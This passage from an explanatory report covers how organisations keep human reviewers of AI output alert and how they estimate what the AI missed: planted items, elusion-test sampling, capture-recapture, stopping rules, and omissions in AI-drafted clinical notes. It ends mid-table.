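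Planting test items may not be enough without feedback. The hospital radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested got no prompt feedback and missed 30% of the inserted cancers. But feedback on every item could backfire, because most of it would confirm that there was nothing to find. So it seems safer to give feedback only on the planted items, including those the reviewer overlooked.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted items from an old date, an odd file name or a picture they have seen before. They will then score well on the tests while real misses keep turning up elsewhere. A large, varied collection delays this and reduces the risk of training reviewers to look for only a few types of item. Planted items can also help measure recall, but that requires a more carefully chosen set.

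### Limits on volume and time

EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes during a session, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. A limit is reasonable, since wandering attention seems to cause many misses of rare targets, but little research supports setting it specifically at 20 minutes.

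Limiting the length of review sessions can be expensive. Reading 1,000 unflagged items at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, or 25 sessions of 20 minutes. The organisation has to find other work for reviewers between sessions or hire more of them.

Capping the number of items per day gives reviewers less reason to rush. A minimum time per item is easier to impose, but reviewers can more easily get around it by opening an item and waiting. An organisation that already plants test items can choose its own limit by checking whether reviewers miss more of them late in a session.

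### Separating audit from operations

People who handle alerts all day have little time to look for problems the system didn't flag. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney recommends giving that job to different people, who work away from the live queue. They would regularly check samples of the alerts and of the items the system passed, comparing each with the source data as if the system had given no result.

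Coney bases this on reasoning rather than a trial. A missed fraud may first appear weeks later as a disputed charge, in a department that never sees the alert queue. The argument is persuasive, but a separate team costs money and may know less about the cases than the people who handle them daily.

Auditors who read only unflagged items also face the problem of rare targets, and they have even more reason to expect nothing. One way to reduce this problem is to mix in flagged items and hide the flags. In the running example, a batch of 900 unflagged and 100 flagged items would have about 51 items with a target, or 5% instead of 0.1%. The known targets also test the auditors, but the test is fairly easy because the targets the AI found are probably more obvious than the ones it missed.

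The audit is of little use if its results go only to a manager whose performance figures they would damage, or if auditors keep finding misses and nobody changes the threshold, the instructions or the choice of items to review.

### Training on the system's known failures

Training should include real cases the system missed, shown as the reviewer would have seen them at the time. Pesapane recommends writing one line whenever a radiologist overrules the AI or changes their mind because of it. After a year, the department will have a record of where the system fails on the department's own patients. The record contains only disagreements, so somebody has to add the cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

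Some evidence suggests that warnings help. After the Polish colonoscopy study, its lead researchers answered their critics in the same journal, citing an experiment by Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson in which telling people that a detection aid could be wrong helped them find cancers. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed the wrong rating in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Early training may therefore be worthwhile, although each group had only two people.

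Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment with the fictitious mammography AI, told the Radiological Society of North America that it could help to show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reaches its results, and make them feel accountable for their decisions. But a low probability may reassure a reader who ought to keep looking, as low scores may have done in the Nottingham eye-tracking study. Accountability could also make reviewers agree with the AI more often if they think they will have to justify every disagreement.

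Warnings can also make people distrust correct flags, or look only for the failures on the list. The list needs updating after every new version of the software, which may fix some of those errors and introduce others.

### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

All these practices depend on reviewers who can find a target without help. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that using AI weakens this ability. According to Sánchez, it was the only study to provide direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

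Four centres introduced AI that marks polyps on the screen in late 2021. The equipment then switched the AI on or off depending on the day. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, when staff were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

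| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, so any loss may have involved mostly less dangerous growths.

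The patients may have changed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. Endoscopists may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), commenting on the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers the missing times important and notes that detection was low throughout by American standards.

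The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In Poland, however, endoscopists working with AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the endoscopists' skill may have declined and that the AI restored only part of it. But a different mix of patients or a faster pace would produce the same pattern.

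A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after AI use ended. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. This apparent lasting gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy.

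The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss might be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their trial also can't rule out a real decline, because the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed one centre for three years and also found no decline without AI. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates even improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and over three years people could have improved for other reasons.

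A loss of skill is plausible but unproven, and an organisation can look for one in its own staff. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. They argue that doctors can reasonably practise some tasks less when AI does them well, provided they can still manage when it fails. If staff practise on past cases, current patients still get the AI's help.

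### Where future reviewers learn

Experienced reviewers acquired their skill before they had AI, and their successors may never develop the same skill. In another letter on the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to watch for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically.

The limited evidence on trainees is fairly encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegians did not get worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

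But these trainees were still doing colonoscopies. In document review, junior lawyers learn what a relevant document looks like by doing the first reading, which the AI may take over entirely. A firm could save money for years before it ran short of people able to tell that the AI had missed something. The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about this risk.

Organisations can have juniors read a random sample of unflagged items without AI, with a senior colleague checking their work. This audits the AI while training the juniors. The seniors must read the items the juniors passed as well as their findings, or the juniors' misses will go unseen too. Juniors also need some batches with plenty of known targets, because they can't learn to recognise something they see once in 1,000 items.

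### Signs that the review has become a formality

If reviewers almost never disagree with the AI, they may have stopped checking. This is easy to assess for flagged items. Half of the flags in the running example are false, so a reviewer who confirms nearly all of them can't be checking properly unless the system has become more precise. An independent check of a few dozen confirmed flags would test whether it has.

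When a reviewer finds no targets among unflagged items, there may have been none to find. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 of these items a month, the system's tests suggest that an average of one contains a target, and the reviewer would catch 70% of such targets. That reviewer will report nothing in about half of all months. Over a year, we would expect about eight findings, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 4,000. If a year passes without one, either the system misses far less than its tests suggested or the reviewer isn't catching the misses. A second person can reread a sample to find out which, but the sample has to be large because targets are so rare.

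A very short reading time, such as eight seconds for a 20-page contract, is another warning sign. But the reviewer may have recognised a duplicate, or opened the contract in another program that doesn't record the time. Short times can also be legitimate for easy items, and the senior readers in GEMINI dealt with most of the AI's prompts in 30 seconds or less. It is therefore better to check whether reading times rise with the length and difficulty of the item than to look at the average. A reviewer who spends six seconds on everything is probably clicking through without reading.

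Missing planted items is the most direct sign, but small numbers can mislead. A good reviewer who catches 90% of planted items will still miss three or more out of 20 about a third of the time. Reviewers may also miss an item because it is unrealistic or contains too little evidence for anyone to find the target. If most colleagues miss the same item, the organisation should examine the item before blaming the reviewer. If one reviewer keeps missing items that the others catch, a supervisor should first ask about workload and interruptions, since more training won't help someone who has too little time to look.

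## Estimating how much was missed

An organisation can estimate how much its system missed without reading every item it left unflagged. The usual method is the elusion test, in which a person reads a random sample of the unflagged items and counts the targets. Planted items, later outcomes and a second search give other estimates, though each can overlook different misses.

### The elusion test

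The test works as follows:

1. Fix the threshold and the instructions, and leave them alone until the test is over.
2. List every item that the system scored and did not flag. Items it couldn't process belong on a separate list, for people to read.
3. Choose the sample size, then draw that many items at random, giving every item on the list the same chance.
4. Give the sample to someone qualified to recognise a target, without the AI's scores. Mix in some flagged items so that the reader doesn't expect to find nothing.
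5. Have a second person check every target the reader reports.
6. Divide the number of misses by the number of unflagged items in the sample. This gives the elusion rate. Multiply it by the total number of unflagged items to estimate all the misses.
7. Calculate an upper limit on the misses as well.

Ahmadia and colleagues add a second pass, in which the reader sees the system's decisions and reconsiders any disagreements while somebody logs the changes. This can catch slips, but it can also lead the reader to defer to the AI. The organisation should therefore calculate the result with and without the logged changes.

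In the running example, people have confirmed 900 targets among the flagged items, and 98,200 items remain unflagged. Unknown to the organisation, 100 of the unflagged items are also targets. A random sample of 1,500 unflagged items will contain about 1.5 of these missed targets on average. The table shows what the organisation would conclude from the four most likely results.

| Misses in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in all | Estimated recall | Upper limit on misses | Lowest plausible recall |
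|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | 100% | 196 | 82% |
| 1 | 33% | 65 | 93% | 310 | 74% |
| 2 | 25% | 131 | 87% | 410 | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 196 | 82% | 505 | 64% |

The true recall is 90% in every row, but the estimates range from 82% to 100%. The upper limits are at 95% confidence, so a limit calculated this way will be too low in at most 5% of tests.

The limit in the first row comes from the rule of three. If the elusion rate is p, the chance that n sampled items contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the sample contains no misses, the upper limit on the elusion rate is about 3/n. For 1,500 items, the limit is 0.2%, or 196 of the 98,200 unflagged items. If the system found 900 targets and missed 196, its recall is 82%. So even if a sample of 1,500 contains no misses, the system may have missed nearly a fifth of the targets.

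### How large a sample?

It is better to start from the recall the organisation wants to demonstrate and work backwards. With 900 targets found, a recall of at least 90% allows at most 900/0.9 − 900 = 100 misses, or 0.102% of the unflagged items. The organisation must therefore read about 3/0.00102 ≈ 2,950 unflagged items and find no misses. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 25 hours.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with 97% recall would fail more than half the time, and one with 99% recall about a quarter of the time. The test is deliberately strict, failing a system with exactly 90% recall 95% of the time, because a more lenient test would also pass many systems just below 90%. An organisation that has time for more reading can use a sample of about 7,600 and allow up to three misses. This gives the same protection against a system below 90%, and one with 97% recall would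 pass about four times in five.

A smaller sample is enough when targets are more common or the required recall is lower. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. For recall to be at least 75%, no more than 1,333 of the unread documents, or 1.33%, can be relevant. A sample of 1,078 unread documents would be enough to show this if no more than seven were relevant.

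The organisation has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted misses before anyone starts reading. If it keeps adding items until the result looks good, the 95% limit no longer holds.

### Why a low elusion rate can accompany poor recall

Many people in legal work instead use a standard sample of about 385 documents, which estimates a percentage to within 5 points at 95% confidence. That margin is far too coarse for an elusion rate. In the running example, 5% of the unflagged items is 4,910, nearly five times the number of targets in the whole collection.

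The ACEDS article shows how little such a sample can reveal. Lawyers have left 100,000 documents unread, and a random sample of 383 contains five relevant ones. This suggests that between 400 and 3,000 of the unread documents are relevant. If the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, their recall was between 91% and 99%. If they had found only 4,000, it was between 57% and 91%. The elusion rate is the same in both cases, but the second collection had far fewer relevant documents, so the same number of misses is a much larger share of them.

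According to Ahmadia and colleagues, lawyers misunderstand the sample size of 385. Estimating recall to within 5 points takes 385 relevant documents, so if 1% of documents are relevant, reviewers have to read about 38,500.

Even a fairly large elusion sample can leave recall very uncertain. In their earlier example, where 2% of documents were relevant, the estimated recall of 67% is based on just ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, and the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the total number of relevant documents as exactly 10,000, although that figure came from an earlier sample.

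### Coverage audits and the minimum amount of reading

Elusion tests can require a lot of reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that there is a limit to how much of this reading a cleverer method could save.

Their first result is that checking only the flagged items can never establish a useful limit on the number of misses. Two collections could contain the same flagged items, while the unflagged items are all clean in one and all targets in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged items can't tell the two collections apart, so any limit that is valid for both has to allow for every unflagged item being a miss.

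The second result is that, with any valid method, ruling out m or more misses among N unflagged items requires reading a number of them roughly proportional to N/m. This holds even if reviewers choose each item based on what they found in the previous ones and have also read every flagged item. In the running example, suppose a method may wrongly pass a system with more than 100 misses at most 5% of the time, and must pass a flawless system at least 95% of the time. Reviewers then have to read at least about 875 unflagged items on average. A simple random sample requires a little under 2,950, so no method that meets these limits could cut the reading by much more than two-thirds.

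The proof covers methods that must work wherever the misses are. An organisation that trusts its system's scores to show where the misses are can read fewer items, but its conclusion is then only as reliable as those scores.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show how to put a lower limit on recall when nobody has reviewed all the flags. In their example, a system flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, so there are at most 853 misses. They also read 500 flagged sentences and find that 100 are relevant, so the flags contain at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall is therefore at least 85%, with 95% confidence for the two limits together. One miss among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and reduced the lower limit on recall to 79%.

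These limits are called "finite-sample" because they hold at the actual sample size, whereas many textbook formulas are accurate only for large samples. They are valid only if the organisation stops changing the system before looking at the audit results. If engineers use misses found in the audit to improve the system, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version.

Comparing several thresholds raises a similar problem, since one of them may pass by luck. Showing that the elusion rate is at most 1% takes 299 clean items for one threshold, but 528 for each of ten thresholds tested together. The organisation can avoid this extra reading by setting its target for misses in advance and testing the lowest threshold first, since that one flags the most items. It then moves up one threshold at a time until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

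### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses tend to have scores just below the threshold, so most items in a simple random sample come from score ranges with few misses. Stratified sampling divides the unflagged items into score bands and samples some bands more heavily. The earlier table of thresholds shows how the 100 misses are distributed by score. In this example, the organisation reads 500 items from each of three bands, or 1,500 in total.

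| Score | Unflagged items | Misses among them | Expected misses in a sample of 500 | Items that each sampled item represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 3,200 | 60 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 to 40 | 15,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Below 20 | 80,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 160 |

Suppose the reader finds nine misses in the top band, one in the middle band and none in the bottom band. Each miss counts for the number of items it represents, so the estimate is 9 × 6.4 + 1 × 30, or about 88 misses, and recall is about 91%. Ignoring the weights would scale the ten misses in 1,500 items up to 655 misses and give a recall of 58%.

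Stratifying makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error, which is how far it typically falls from the truth, drops from about 80 misses with a simple random sample to about 53. But stratifying also loosens the upper bound on misses. By the rule of three, if 500 items sampled from the bottom band contain no misses, there could still be up to 480 in that band. A simple random sample of 1,500 items with no misses would have limited the total for the whole unflagged pile to 196.

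Some misses also have very low scores, because the system doesn't recognise them. The bribery emails that say "catering" would probably be among these, so a sample concentrated near the threshold would be unlikely to include one. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample for most legal reviews, and stratification only where there is a specific reason to expect groups to differ. An organisation that wants both a guarantee and a good estimate can draw a simple random sample large enough for the guarantee and then read extra items near the threshold.

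### Mistakes by the person who reads the sample

The calculations so far assume that the reader recognises every target in the sample. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the hospital radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. If a reader in the running example also missed 30%, a clean sample of 1,500 would be consistent with up to 280 misses instead of 196, and the guaranteed recall would fall from 82% to 76%. In general, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for missed targets by dividing the upper limit by the smallest share of targets the reader can be relied on to catch. The organisation can estimate that share by hiding known targets in the sample.

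False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If the reader wrongly reports one clean item in every thousand as a target, the full count will include about 98 false misses on top of the 100 real ones, and a recall of 90% will look like 82%. A second person should therefore check the reported targets, which is quick because there are usually only a few. Checking for targets the reader overlooked would mean reading the whole sample again.

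The test also leaves out mistakes people made earlier in the process. In a common form of legal review, software ranks the documents, lawyers read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as it learns from their decisions. An elusion test then samples only the documents that no lawyer read, so it can't find a relevant document that a lawyer opened and marked irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example.

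| | Documents | Relevant, according to a sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

An elusion test would count all 250,000 documents marked relevant as correct, add the 80,000 relevant documents in the unread pile, and give a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the review found only 225,000 of about 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

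Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and he chose numbers that make the gap dramatic. But he also cites real reviews with large gaps. In a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, the elusion test found no relevant documents in the discard pile, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, and measured recall at 64%. Both calculations were correct, but reviewers had wrongly rejected many documents that the elusion test never sampled.

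If people have rejected any items, the organisation should sample those too. The danger of missing something among them is smaller where people only confirm the AI's flags, because they reject fewer items.

Nor can any form of sampling reveal targets that the reader wouldn't recognise either, such as the "catering" emails.

### Planted items as a measurement

An organisation can also use planted items, described earlier as a way to keep reviewers alert, to estimate the system's recall. It adds known targets to the incoming material and counts how many the system flags. If the system flags 90 of 100, its estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. The rarity of real targets doesn't affect this margin, so 100 planted items can give a tighter estimate than checking thousands of unflagged items. If reviewers then confirm 81 of the 90 flagged items, the estimated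 recall of the system and reviewers together is 81%.

The estimate is only valid if the planted targets resemble the real ones. Targets that are easy to detect are also easier to collect, so the planted set may contain too many of them. Suppose the system catches 98% of easy targets and 58% of hard ones, and a fifth of real targets are hard. Its true recall is 90%. If only a twentieth of the planted targets are hard, measured recall will be 96%, and the organisation will think it misses 4% of targets instead of 10%.

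The worst source of planted items is the system's own past flags, because the system can already find them and recall will look too high. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that targets found by reviewing flagged items are not a random sample of all targets. Better sources are cases that people found without the AI, targets from random samples of the whole collection, and misses revealed by complaints or later harm. A set of planted items drawn only from past misses will make recall look too low, but it is useful for checking whether an update has fixed those misses.

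Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a related test in which testers alter copies of known targets by changing the wording or adding misspellings or scanning errors, then count how many the system fails to flag. If testers try one random variant of each of 300 known targets and the system flags them all, the average miss rate for such variants is at most about 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of alteration the testers chose.

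### Following outcomes over time

Some misses come to light later, when a patient develops symptoms or a customer disputes a charge. The organisation can then look up whether the system had flagged the case. This check is the only one of these measures that can find a kind of target nobody had thought to look for, because people report harm without knowing what the system was searching for.

Interval cancers are the best-studied example, though some of them grew only after the screening. The news site ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The AI group in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, had about 82 interval cancers. By those estimates, between 16 and 25 of them were visible on the previous mammogram but missed.

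The share of cancers judged to have been missed depends a good deal on how radiologists review the old scans. In the Norwegian review of interval cancers, radiologists who knew where each tumour had appeared saw grounds for calling the woman back in 59% of cases. Someone who knows the location will notice faint signs that a careful radiologist might reasonably have passed over at the time. A fairer review hides the outcome from the radiologists and mixes the old scans with those of women who stayed healthy.

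A randomised trial partly avoids this problem. MASAI's two groups should have had about the same number of new, fast-growing tumours, so a large difference in interval cancers would have suggested that screening missed more cancers in one group than in the other. A single hospital without a comparison group can't make this check.

The length of follow-up also affects the estimate. In the NHS data on Google's mammography AI, the AI's sensitivity was 54% counting the cancers found at the next screening, but it would have been about 73% if follow-up had stopped just before that screening.

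Follow-up is slow. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, by which time a vendor may have updated its software several times. Follow-up also misses people who move away or seek treatment elsewhere, as well as harm that nobody notices. A customer who doesn't read bank statements won't report a fraudulent payment, and a well-hidden bribe may never be discovered.

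### Comparing two separate searches

If two searches cover the same material, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

OncoDaily reports that the AITIC trial in Córdoba detected 252 cancers. Standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, so both found the other 174.

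Of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, the AI strategy also found 174, or 87.9%. If it found the same share of all the cancers, then its 228 cancers were 87.9% of the total:

198 × 228 / 174 ≈ 259

This estimate implies that about seven cancers were missed by both strategies. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 253 to 266.

That interval is misleadingly narrow, because the calculation assumes that the two strategies' errors are independent, and they probably tend to miss the same cancers. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the company that makes the AI, reports that for 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed, only one of the two standard readers had detected the cancer. The figure matches 10 of the 11 cancers in scans that the AI strategy left unread. Those cancers were hard for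 people to detect too, so both strategies probably missed others.

When two searches share weaknesses like this, their findings overlap more than those of independent searches would, so the estimate of the total is too low. As an extreme example, suppose another 50 cancers in Córdoba were too faint for either strategy to detect. The counts would still be 198, 228 and 174, and the formula would still give 259.

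The figure of 259 is therefore best read as a rough minimum. The formula can also overestimate the number of misses when two searches specialise in different things. If a keyword search finds mostly emails and an image classifier finds mostly photographs, their results will overlap very little, and the estimate will be far too high.

An organisation can reduce the problem by choosing a second search that works differently from the first. Two language models with the same instructions are a poor pair because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A model and a tip line for employees would be better. Somebody must also confirm what each search finds, because false alarms would distort the count.

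### When to stop reading

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, face a similar problem. Their database search may return thousands of abstracts. Software ranks these by likely relevance, and people read from the top. At some point they have to stop, and they miss any relevant study ranked below that point.

Most stopping rules are designed to reach a recall target. With one type, reviewers track how often new relevant studies turn up and stop when the rate drops sharply, a point known as the "knee". With another, they first find a few relevant studies by random sampling, then read down the ranking until all of them have appeared. With five such studies, the chance of stopping before half of the relevant studies are found is about 3%.

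Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose that reviewers stop reading studies when the review's conclusion has settled, however many relevant studies remain unread. They used reviews of diagnostic tests, where a reader might ask whether a test's sensitivity is above 75%. After each relevant study, the rule combines the results so far and calculates a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity. Reading stops once the whole interval lies above or below 75%. For the false positive rate, the threshold was 10%.

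They tested the rule on 135 questions from published reviews by checking whether the conclusion at the stopping point matched the one from all the evidence.

| Question | Stopping rule | Documents left unread | Relevant studies found | Same conclusion as all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Settled conclusion | 74.1% | 41.5% | 92.6% |
| Sensitivity | Knee | 74.7% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
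| Sensitivity | Five random studies | 33.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| False positive rate | Settled conclusion | 85.3% | 30.9% | 97.0% |
| False positive rate | Knee | 74.7% | 90.9% | 99.3% |
| False positive rate | Five random studies | 33.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

With the new rule, people can often reach the right conclusion from fewer than half of the relevant studies. But it isn't clearly better than the knee rule. For estimates of sensitivity, the knee rule saved as much reading, found more than twice as many studies and led to the right conclusion more often. The new rule saved more reading only for estimates of false positive rates. However, the knee rule's savings depend on its settings, and a more cautious version left only 8% of documents unread.

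The new rule better identified when the evidence was too weak to justify stopping. Its stop-or-continue result matched the strength of the full evidence for 80% of the sensitivity questions, compared with 59% for the knee rule.

A rule that stops at a settled conclusion checks the confidence interval after every study. This gives it many chances to cross the threshold by luck, so the 95% confidence no longer means what it would for a single check. Fletcher and Stevenson also warn that estimates are unstable when there are few studies. And if the software ranks a certain kind of study low, such as those on children, the conclusion may settle before anyone reads one.

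Their second paper asks whether further reading is worth the cost. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), a reader continues only if

chance that the next document matters × value of removing all doubt > cost of reading it

The value of removing all doubt is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the reader knew the truth. This value shrinks as the reader becomes more certain of the answer.

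They tested the approach on patent applications, where one earlier patent on the same invention is enough for rejection. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, one version read an average of 3.3 documents per application and made the right decision in 92.4% of cases. A rule designed to certify a recall target read 2,148 documents and was always right. Each additional correct decision required reading about 28,000 more documents. They counted a wrong decision as only as bad as reading 500 extra documents, so the short search scored far better. The long search might be justified for a drug patent worth billions.

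The results for systematic reviews were less clear. The new rules generally did better than the recall-based ones when the effort of reading was counted, but a fixed reading limit did best when the decision-maker was willing to act on weak evidence.

Both approaches suit a search that serves one decision, where further relevant documents may add nothing. They don't suit breast screening, where each missed cancer affects a different woman, or a lawsuit where one side must hand over relevant documents whether or not they change the outcome. Those reviews still need a recall target and a sample of the unread items.

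## Checking summaries and reports for what they leave out

A clinical note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy can read exactly like a note about a patient with no allergies. To find the omission, a reviewer has to check the note against what the patient said. Summaries of contracts, interviews and case files also have to be checked against their sources.

Court rules on AI tend to focus on errors a reader can see. In 2026 New York's court system adopted a policy with a model rule that judges may apply to filings. Under the rule, as Williams describes it, anyone who files AI-assisted work must "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Looking up every citation will expose an invented case but not the omission of a binding decision. One New York judge said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they neglect controlling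 appellate decisions.

Doctors who check AI-written notes of their own consultations have an advantage over most reviewers because they were there. But Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor has to remember a detail to notice that it is missing, whereas a false statement only has to be recognised on the page. Remembering gets harder when a doctor sees several patients before checking any of the notes.

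### What AI scribes leave out

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real consultations and found 127 errors in 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares this study with two other audits, including a test of five products in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025). Omissions were the most common type of error in all three, at 54% to 86% of errors.

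Most omissions are minor, but they are so common that they also account for most of the serious errors. For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight acted consultations to seven scribes and had four doctors rate each error from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
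| Invented information | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An invented detail was more than three times as likely to be serious as an omission, but omissions made up 60% of the serious errors. The missing details included family history, smoking and medication.

Most of the scribes seemed to write to a fixed length, producing notes of similar length for a consultation of about 5 minutes and one of about 11. Draper and colleagues found no significant link between a note's length and its number of errors. The type of consultation mattered more. The scribes made a median of five errors on a skin rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain, and none on a headache, where the clinician stated the diagnosis and plan clearly.

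Omissions aren't the most common error in every task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could also see the medicines. It recorded 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories, making 36 false entries and only 10 omissions. A medication history has a predictable structure, with a name, strength and dose for each drug, which probably makes it harder to leave something out unnoticed.

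Any count of omissions also depends on what a note should contain. In a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. They confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. When they varied the strictness of the review, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. A buyer comparing two vendors' omission rates therefore needs to know that the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

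People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two research collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in one collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. On five standard cases, however, notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower for quality than notes from 18 human note takers, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026).

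### Physicians checking AI-drafted messages

Another 2025 study led by Biro, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. Two were false statements: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach bugs for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

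In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated draft replies that included four errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error. Only five caught the one in the reply about the child, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy.

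Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, between a quarter and a third of each. Two drafts of each kind are too few to show that the two are equally hard to catch. These omissions also differ from a fact missing from a clinical note, because the physicians had the patient's message in front of them and could use their medical training to work out what the reply should have included. A reader of a clinical note who never heard the consultation has no such help.

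### Asking a second AI to find the gaps

Checking every summary against its source takes a lot of time, so many organisations use a second language model, often called an AI judge, to compare the two and report any problems. This works fairly well for finding false statements but much less well for finding omissions.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version of the task. It gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth removed, then asked for the missing parts. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. It scored the answers with F1, which combines recall and precision and reaches 100% only when both are perfect.

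| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
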